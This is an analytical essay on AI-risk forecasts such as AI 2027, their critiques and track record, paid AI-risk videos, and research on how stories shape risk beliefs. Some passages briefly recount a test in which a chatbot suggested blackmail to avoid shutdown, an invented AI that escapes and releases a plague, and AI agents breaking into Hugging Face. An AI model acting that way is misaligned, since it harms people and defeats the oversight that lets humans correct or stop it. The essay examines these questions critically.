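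| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | about 262,000 hours | 90 months | 40 months |
| Without limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

On the faster curve, AI can do tasks of any length before the end of 2029, whatever its starting horizon. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, though they did not defend the curve as literally true at infinity. titotal thought this argument was weak support for a curve that has so much influence on the result.

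titotal also found that the team had publicised a graph that did not come from the model, and that they had built further speed-ups into the "exponential" version, so it was not exponential either. Titotal then drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never.

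Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, paid titotal $500 for the corrections, dropped one argument and agreed that the graph was misleading. Lifland maintained, however, that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility despite the errors. A revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, put the chance at about 25% to 40%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered their forecast the best available despite its flaws and challenged critics to produce a better one. A third party, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but thought that the demand for a close match with past data went too far in places.

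titotal's six curves still matter for how much the date should move a reader. If modellers can reach almost any year by choosing a curve, the year they publish mostly reflects their judgement. That judgement deserves some weight, since Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did well and Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by RAND. But it is testimony from skilled forecasters, and the graphs made it look like a measurement.

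### How the early dates have fared

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, reported that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the 2025 predictions against events and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario places 21 months after publication would happen after 32 months, in December 2027. They later raised the 65% figure to 75%.

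The average hid large differences. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The biggest shortfall was in uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift mattered most and stood at only 17% on the team's own scorecard. Kokotajlo replied that the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story, and that uplift had grown from that lower base at roughly the predicted rate.

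By August the team judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. In the story the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. The team doubted this had happened, because they thought they would have heard about it. They also thought OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than the story gives OpenBrain.

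The team's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, as reasons for the move earlier.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
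| Early 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts from 2026 are for when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI coding tools. The 2025 milestone was slightly more demanding. Lifland was still very uncertain in August, when he saw a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

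The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Every member of the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the best human researchers in the world, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

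Even the most aggressive version of their latest model, the successor to the one titotal had criticised, put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. titotal's doubts about the modelling have therefore proved partly right, though this time the forecast was too slow. The new estimate also rests heavily on one report about one company, and at METR's lower bound the acceleration would be much less surprising.

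The opening chapters of *AI 2027* have held up better than most forecasts from the same period. Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated recent AI progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The takeover comes later in the scenario, so events cannot yet confirm it. One reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge break after that, and pointed out that the first does not imply the second. The November estimate matters because evidence of AI speeding up AI research bears on the second story more directly than benchmark scores do.

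The project has also taken on an advocacy role. In April 2025 the team wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 they used their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The same people can make a forecast and campaign on it, but the campaigning gives readers a reason to examine the forecast more carefully.

### Scenario scrutiny

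The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also wants other advocates to write scenarios. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own best interests. If a plan's supporters cannot write such a story, the plan probably has a flaw.

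Writing a scenario can show that a plan has no content or rests on a poor analogy. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may find, on trying to write the scene, that they don't know who would do what. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI does all office work and then learns to control robots, the retrained workers may have no jobs to move into. Someone who wants to "beat China" has to decide what the winner does in the year before China catches up. Legal liability for AI companies may deter some risky products but have no effect on OpenBrain's decision whether to switch off Agent-4.

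The team drafted their next scenario with the United States and China agreeing to pause AI development, then noticed that neither country would have had the technology to check that the other was complying. They added a crash programme to build it, which also changed the team's own priorities.

The method also suits smaller policies. Suppose a campaigner proposes that banks delay every first-time transfer by a day to defeat fake kidnapping calls. In a story about one such call, the caller would soon send the parent to a shop that wires money abroad, as Deborah Del Mastro's caller did, and the bank would never handle the payment. Del Mastro's documented case exposes this gap just as well, and nobody can accuse the campaigner of contriving the plot.

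The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client should require but which does not earn the contract. It also lists drawbacks. Readers cannot tell from a story which parts its writers are sure of, as Yudkowsky had complained. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, and writing one can make writers more confident while they are still confused about whatever they glossed over. Writers may also overestimate how likely the future they have pictured is, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The project's remedy is to write several scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them.

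One reader of the blog thought that every scenario implicitly decides who has the authority to pause, check or overrule, and that many plans fail because nobody has it. Another doubted that rulers follow their interests, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the test was only a sanity check. A plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally as long as its author argues that the leader will. A deeper weakness, suggested by MIRI's complaint about miracles in the slowdown ending, is that the person testing the plan also writes the plot. The test would be harder to pass if an opponent of the plan wrote the other side's moves.

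### A plague and a market crash

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against treating fiction as evidence in 2007, but his 2025 book with MIRI president Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a long invented scenario in the middle. They first argue that companies cannot reliably give a superhuman AI the goals they want, then tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Humanity eventually dies out.

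Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot predict how events would unfold, and that the real course would probably be stranger than their story. But they say they can predict the outcome, much as a novice can predict losing to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. Their book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. Scott Alexander, who shares many of their worries and helped write *AI 2027*, found the Sable story needlessly dramatic.

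*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the Sable story as one of many routes to the same harm, so a reader who refutes the story has refuted only that route. For the same reason, the story cannot support the near-certainty claimed in the title. That claim depends on the argument that comes before the story. Yudkowsky has therefore kept to his old rule against generalizing from fictional evidence, although a reader who remembers only the plague is still treating the story as evidence.

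In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an economic scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and their lost income damages the businesses and lenders that relied on it. American unemployment passes 10%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak. The preface presents the memo as a scenario rather than a prediction, meant to explore a possibility that few people had modelled.

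On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1.7%. Shares in several companies named in the memo, including American Express and DoorDash, fell by roughly 7%, and many news reports blamed the memo. These falls are fair evidence that the memo had some effect, because a general scare would not have hit those companies in particular. But President Trump had announced higher tariffs that weekend, and traders were already selling shares in companies they thought AI might hurt. IBM shares fell by about 13% the same day, after Anthropic described how its software could modernise the old programming code that IBM's customers depend on. With these other causes at work, nobody can say how far the market would have fallen without the memo.

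In a rebuttal, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, cited rising job advertisements for software engineers and argued that businesses adopt new technology gradually. Readers can compare the memo's figures with official statistics in 2028. The fall in share prices is evidence only that some investors found the story worrying, or expected other investors to.

### Paying for an audience

When a reader urged Kokotajlo to start a TikTok channel, he answered in the comments of the AI Futures Project that he had no account, thought the format "lowbrow" and would leave advocacy to others. Other people have made videos about his scenario. The notice for a discussion evening called *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?* recommended a 35-minute film by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a 37-minute one from the YouTube channel Species, titled *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*.

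Some campaign groups now pay for videos about AI risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

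Drew Spartz, who runs Species, told the fellows how he had revived a video that flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The experiment used an invented situation, so nobody was at risk of blackmail or murder. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over.

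Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, argues that the payments are justified because the public knows little about the danger and gets much of its information from online creators. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their worries about AI. Hank Green, whose science channel carried ControlAI's sponsored post, said he wants viewers to hear many opinions and pointed to unpaid interviews with critics of the hype. He leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

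David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed inflammatory language. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that does not establish a motive. Both sides of the debate pay for persuasion, and political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI run campaigns against AI safety advocates. Merve Hickok, who heads a centre for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field and distracted officials from the technology's effects on civil rights.

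A sponsorship notice identifies who paid for a video, but not whether a scene shows a real event, a staged test or a scriptwriter's invention. Viewers who see the notice may assume that it also covers the scene's origin.

### "A story imposed by the AI industry"

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball attacked the story behind all these campaigns in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only gasp. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims came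 from.

Ball thinks the AI industry has been allowed to choose the terms of the debate. It draws on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and the idea that a product might end the world flatters the people who make it. Ball would rather challenge that framing than argue over probabilities.

The motive Ball describes weakens the evidence. If a company gains by seeming to hold world-ending power, its employees might talk of extinction whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio of their testimony falls towards 1. But that explanation fits some speakers poorly. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Yudkowsky was warning about extinction years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he wants both to stop. Kokotajlo's usual answer to the charge of science fiction is that the largest technology companies say they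 are building superintelligence and that leading scientists say it could kill everyone. That will not satisfy Ball, who objects to taking insiders' word for it, and viewers of an interview that offers only a percentage have nothing else to go on.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. A considerable number of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states, which outsiders cannot observe. Few of the papers considered who owns the data centres, how governments would respond or what companies want. The three researchers borrow Nordmann's complaint about the dropped "if" and would move attention from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions that would have to hold before it could happen.

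The review covers papers found in a September 2024 search, before *AI 2027* was published and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out the books and websites where most of these stories appear. It describes such futures as impossible to prove or disprove. That is too strong for *AI 2027*, because people have been checking its early chapters against events since 2025, but it remains true of the ending until the date arrives.

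The point Bareis and colleagues make about society also applies to *AI 2027*. The scenario works out chip supplies and research speeds in detail, but a reader of Second Thoughts complained that in the hopeful ending almost everyone loses their job and nobody is angry, because the government pays them. A reader of AI Futures Project, who described himself as a hardware engineer, said that factories and robots would still advance one physical prototype at a time. Both objections concern the conditions that Bareis and colleagues want writers to examine, and the *AI 2027* team could test either by adding a player to its next tabletop exercise.

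## How stories change what the public believes about risks

Campaigners who pay for videos about AI, like the film-makers who staged a national blackout, assume that stories change their audience. A parent who hears about a fake kidnapping call might change in four ways. They may feel that it could happen in their own family (psychological closeness), decide that banks should delay transfers to strangers (attitude), raise their estimate of how many families will get such a call this year (judged probability), and agree a password with their children (behaviour).

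Any of these can change without the others. A parent may support the delay without ever expecting a call, or feel shaken and do nothing. Advocates need to change attitudes to get a new law passed, and behaviour to make families safer. Whether a story has misled people about a risk depends mainly on how likely they think the risk is.

### Absorbed readers argue less

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". It combines attention, mental imagery and feeling, and a person deep in a novel may not notice someone entering the room. Richard Gerrig, who introduced the idea, compared readers to travellers who lose touch with parts of home and come back somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) based a theory of persuasion on this comparison.

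Readers absorbed in a story are less likely to check its claims against what they know, as a careful reader of an editorial would, because they are following the plot and contradictory facts are harder to recall. Green and Brock drew on Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people accept a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to reject it. Absorbed readers have little wish to make that effort, and a story that never states its message gives them few reasons to. Green and Brock therefore expected these readers to do less counter-arguing, or silent objecting to a persuasive message. They also thought that a vivid story can feel like first-hand experience, and that readers who grow fond of a character give more weight to what happens to that character.

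Researchers tested whether being absorbed in a story changes what readers believe. They used a true account from the surgeon Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. After reading it, 97 students estimated how often someone in the United States is stabbed to death, choosing from eight options that ranged from every ten minutes to every month. They did the same for stabbing deaths at Ohio malls and filled in a questionnaire that measured their absorption. On a score that combined the two estimates, the more absorbed students averaged 11.35 and the less absorbed 10.26, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The gap was about 0.3 in two further experiments with the same story. The more absorbed students were also somewhat more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom.

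These results cover judged probability and attitude, but they compare more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. Everyone read the story, so the results do not show how much it changed the average reader's views. Fearful people might also be more easily absorbed by a story about a murder. To check this, Green and Brock recorded 50 students' beliefs some weeks before they read the story, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story's message also fell, which is better evidence that absorption causes some of the change.

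There is less evidence that absorption in a story reduces counter-arguing. Green and Brock had students list their thoughts, but could not classify responses like "Horrifying" as agreement or disagreement. In another experiment, absorbed readers found fewer things in the story that seemed false. That fits the theory, though people who enjoy a story may simply judge it less harshly.

### Vivid cases against stated frequencies

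The students had no statistics to weigh against Katie's death. Even when researchers who study exemplification give people a stated frequency along with a few vivid cases, the cases often influence people's judgments more. Zillmann (2020) explains in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* that this happens because dangerous incidents force people to pay attention and enter memory with little thought. The most upsetting ones stay in long-term emotional memory. Someone who reads that distress scams cost Americans a little over $5 million in a year, and then reads about a woman collapsing in a supermarket, will probably remember the woman better than the figure.

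For *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann wrote eight versions of a magazine report on carjacking. The versions combined four levels of distortion in the sample cases, from minimal to extreme, with either precise or imprecise statistics. The cases distorted readers' picture of carjacking more after a week than immediately after reading.

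Cases can mislead readers about a risk even when the cases and the accompanying statistics are accurate. For example, a hypothetical report might state that one carjacking in ten injures the driver, then describe five carjackings, four of which put the driver in hospital. A reader who generalized from those cases would expect 80 injured drivers in every 100 carjackings, instead of the 10 implied by the statistic.

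*Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media* (Worrell, 2006) cites earlier work by Krupat and colleagues, which found that an abstract statistic can outweigh a concrete case under some conditions. Vivid cases also have less influence on the risk estimates of people who are good at statistical reasoning.

### False facts that outlast the story

Stories can also spread errors about matters that have little to do with the plot. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, recruited 81 people in Cologne and gave 58 of them a 19-page version of *The Kidnapping*, a story in which a student's parents and friends stage his kidnapping. The characters also discuss health and other everyday subjects, and this version contained eight true and eight false assertions about the real world, including the false claim that exercise weakens the heart and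 lungs. The other 23 people read a story that mentioned none of these subjects. About half of the 81 rated the assertions on a nine-point scale straight after reading, and the rest did so about two weeks later.

On subjects where the story had been false, readers tested immediately were 0.34 points further from the truth than the comparison group, and those tested two weeks later were 0.61 points further. The true assertions made no reliable difference. Appel and Richter call the growth a sleeper effect. They think people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from fiction, so they lose their reason to doubt it. Readers who enjoyed thinking hard were no less influenced by the false claims than others. Readers were slightly less sure of their answers than the comparison group immediately after the story, but almost as sure two weeks later.

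The evidence for the growth is weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. Each reader answered only once, so the comparison is between two groups of 29. The increase of 0.27 points has a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of about 0.18, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. Appel and Richter's significant result compares the false assertions with the true ones, and the gap between those grew from 0.34 to 0.76 points partly because agreement with the true assertions also rose a little. They did not measure absorption or test whether readers had forgotten where a claim came from. Even after the larger shift, someone who firmly believed in exercise would still believe in it.

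The research using *The Kidnapping* did not have anyone judge a risk, so it did not directly measure any of the four outcomes. But technology thrillers contain many technical claims, such as how much recorded speech is needed to clone a voice or whether a bank can recall a payment. If Appel and Richter are right, viewers may come to believe a false claim even when they know the plot is invented. Other experiments have tested whether a clear label would prevent this.

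### Pooling the experiments

Experiments with a few dozen readers can easily mislead, so researchers average the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, reported correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with its message, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The last column of the table converts these correlations into standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

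| Outcome | Studies | People | Correlation | Approximate gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These effects are modest. A gap of 0.39 means that a random person who heard the story has about a 61% chance of holding an attitude closer to its message than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The effect on behaviour is the largest but is based on only five studies. The average for beliefs may include some judgments of how likely something is, but it combines them with every other kind of belief.

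Health campaigns have had less success with stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of 0.063 between stories and persuasion, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Audio and video stories had a reliable effect, but printed ones did not. Stories helped persuade people to take tests or precautions, but not to give up a habit.

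Whether stories have more influence than statistics depends on the outcome. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* pooled studies and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more on intentions. The result for attitudes was different in fourteen experiments that compared narrative with non-narrative messages, some of which measured effects at a later date. In those experiments, stories did better on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, and better on behaviour later, but no better on beliefs. On the evidence so far, campaigners have reason to prefer a story to a plain message if they want people to plan some action, but not if they want people to hold accurate beliefs.

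Most stories about technology risk are also meant to frighten. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015), the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, covers 127 articles and 27,372 people. People who saw a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction it recommended than people who saw a less frightening message or none. This is an average over attitudes, intentions and behaviours, and most of the studies measured only one of the three.

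Two features of the message or its advice went with larger effects:

| Feature | Gap when present | Gap when absent |
|---|---|---|
| The message says that people can take the recommended action, or that it works | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The action is needed only once, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not make it more effective, though only 21 of the 248 groups of participants allowed that comparison. They found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, which weakens Lawson's conclusion about *American Blackout* that extreme fear appeals are counterproductive when they offer no effective response. Messages that offered no effective response worked about half as well as those that did, but still moved people in the intended direction. However, results varied widely between the pooled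 studies, and some earlier meta-analyses had found no effect or even a harmful one, so a particular film could still do harm.

Most of the messages concerned health, such as smoking, cancer or HIV, and told individuals what to do. A viewer who hears that superhuman AI may kill everyone by 2030 cannot take a protective step like getting vaccinated. The researchers recorded whether a message stressed the audience's personal risk, but not whether people's estimates of that risk changed or became more accurate.

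### The As-If Machine

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about a danger disrupting their own lives, whereas fixed stories show what happens to somebody else. Each participant fills in a form about their circumstances. One AI agent uses the answers to write an opening scene, a second predicts how the event would affect that person, and a third turns the predicted effects into a plot. As the participant continues the story, a fourth agent suggests a few words at each pause, which the participant can accept or ignore.

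The Michigan researchers tested the machine on American adults in two experiments. The first, in April 2026, was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. One group used the machine to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whom a new immune therapy cured of cancer. A third used the machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. In August, 894 people took part in a similar experiment on satellite cybersecurity. The first group used the machine to write about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, and the second read a scenario of such an attack from a NATO workshop.

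Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt, for example whether they could imagine it affecting their own lives, and answered policy questions. The table gives the machine's advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
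| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed strongly only in the one about satellites. Participants rated how likely they were to vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. The average rating out of 100 was 72 after people wrote their own story, 62 after the NATO scenario, and 58 after unrelated writing.

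The expert-written stories are more like what advocates normally publish, and they had much less effect. Compared with unrelated writing, they made the issue feel closer by about 0.4 standard deviations for science funding and 0.5 for satellites. But attitude scores rose by only about 0.12 for satellite security, which could be chance, and did not rise for science funding. So a conventional scenario can make a danger feel near without changing what people want done about it.

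Ashkinaze and colleagues think that attitudes to science funding moved less because people had already made up their minds. In two years of American national news, the phrase "science funding" appeared in 493 stories, while the two phrases for satellite security appeared in 17. Political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to science funding as in attitudes to satellites. Among people who knew little about science funding, the machine-written story did shift attitudes, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, but it had no effect on those who knew more.

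The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also asked different questions. The satellite experiment used seven items on importance, spending and voting. The science funding experiment used two, both poor measures of policy support. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant in the past decade, which a story about a future wait is unlikely to change. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research. Average answers were 17% to 19%, many times the actual share of under 1%, so many people were probably guessing.

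It is also unclear whether closeness produced the change in attitudes. People who felt closer to an issue supported action on it more strongly, and in a statistical model, closeness accounted for more than half of the machine's advantage over the expert-written stories. But the researchers asked about closeness and support in the same sitting and did not assign closeness at random, so some third factor could explain the link. In the same model, the machine increased transportation only through closeness, which suggests that feeling personally affected mattered more than becoming lost in the story.

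The 14-month wait was among the details participants most often praised for making the issue concrete, and among those they most often criticised as unbelievable. One satellite participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so occupied with their own imaginary troubles that they lost sight of the policy. Two people complained that the machine had added false details about their lives, in one case a call to an aunt who had died.

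Some participants learned facts they could check, such as how many everyday services, including card payments, rely on satellites. But the stories began with the attack already under way, so participants could learn how much harm an attack would do and nothing about how likely one was. That likelihood is the "if" that Nordmann accused ethicists of dropping. A real case would have given participants a little more information about it. For example, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite network run by the American company Viasat.

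The same method could make a danger that does not exist feel personal, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. They told participants the general scenario in advance and let them reject any suggestion, but someone else could leave out the notice and steer the plot harder.

### Which outcomes researchers have measured

| Work | Felt closeness | Attitude | Judged probability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
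| Green and Brock | No | Yes | Yes, as the frequency of stabbings | No |
| Appel and Richter | No | No | No, only beliefs about general facts | No |
| Braddock and Dillard | No | Yes | Not separately from other beliefs | Yes, in five studies |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, often by self-report |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, only voting intentions |

The experiment closest to technology risk advocacy therefore did not measure whether people became too frightened or whether they became any safer. Ashkinaze and colleagues also took all their measurements within minutes of the task, so nobody knows whether the closeness lasted a week.

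In a fuller test, researchers could ask participants, before the story and again a month later, to estimate the chance that an attack will interrupt satellite services in their country within five years. They could also check whether participants had set aside cash in case card payments failed. A higher estimate would not by itself prove that the story had misled anyone, because some people underestimate the risk at first. To tell whether it had, researchers would need a risk with a reliable record, so distress scams may be a better subject than satellite attacks. The FBI's count of these scams is incomplete, but researchers could compare it with participants' estimates before and after a story like Del Mastro's.

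## How AI risk material affects newcomers and experts

Researchers have already run parts of such a test on warnings about AI. Two teams asked people how likely an AI catastrophe was, presented a case for worrying, and then asked again. Other teams measured agreement with statements about AI, or worry about jobs. Nearly all of them used arguments, news reports or forecasts, and only one small pilot compared an invented story with other texts. The studies are therefore more useful for comparing newcomers with experts than for judging the effect of invented stories.

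### Readers without a technical background

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether descriptions that make AI sound human change what people think of it. Most of their 815 American participants, none of whom had a computer science degree or had taken a course on AI, read neutral explainers. To check that one reading session could change anybody's views, the researchers gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet instead. It contained an excerpt from the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, without any of its invented stories. The other two items were a newspaper profile of Geoffrey Hinton from when he left Google and Anthropic's account of a staged test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

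The table gives the change in the average answer, on five-point scales, between the start and the end of the session.

| What participants rated | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How far testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

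Hou and colleagues found strong evidence for the falls in the first two rows. In the third row, people who had just read about AI escaping human control agreed slightly less than before that it might. But the statements about control were different before and after the reading, and every group agreed less with the second set, which suggests that those statements were harder to accept. The Doomsday readers' agreement fell the least, so they probably ended up more worried than the other groups.

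Participants in this experiment did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and they were not questioned again on a later day. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young did ask for probabilities, and found small changes. They polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in one main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, according to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 24%.

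Grace and Young included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They presented it, like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, although it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. One participant rated a genuine argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Whether readers say a text was convincing is therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

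The answer format also affected people's estimates, which were lower when they chose from buttons, including "under 1%" and "1–5%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. With a slider, more people raised their estimates and more lowered them, probably because it is hard to find the same spot twice, so some of these shifts were not real changes of mind.

In an earlier round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Grace and Young later attributed this to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in two later rounds without them. If they are right, the effect of an argument about AI risk depends heavily on which side speaks last, and in most films and campaign videos that is the campaigner.

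The ranking of the arguments is less certain, because each was tested on only about 45 people. The arguments that raised estimates the most were about human processes getting out of control, such as many people having dangerous tools. Arguments about hostile or superior machines, the usual subject of robot films, raised estimates less, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the appeal quoted experts as giving extinction a chance of about 5%, which was lower than many participants' initial estimates.

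### A story beside three other texts

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which a hundred Americans each read one of four short texts. One described experts' concerns, one explained how an AI might pursue its instructions too literally, and one used an analogy by Ajeya Cotra about a child in charge of a business. The fourth was a hypothetical story in which people gradually lose control to AI. Participants spent an average of about three minutes reading, then reported how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation.

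Overall, 79% said they were more concerned. The story scored highest on Wilson's scale of increased concern, with an average of 1.88, and the text about literal instructions scored lowest, with 1.24. If all four texts were equally persuasive, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Wilson concluded that influencing the public is "highly tractable", but the pilot does not support so strong a claim. Twenty of the readers were friends and family. Wilson asked about concern only after the reading, in a form that invited people to credit the text, and responses to AI Impacts' dummy argument show how readily people do that. The four texts also made different points, so even if the story had clearly done best, the reason could have been its subject, the slow loss of control, rather than its form.

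### Telling people that it will happen soon

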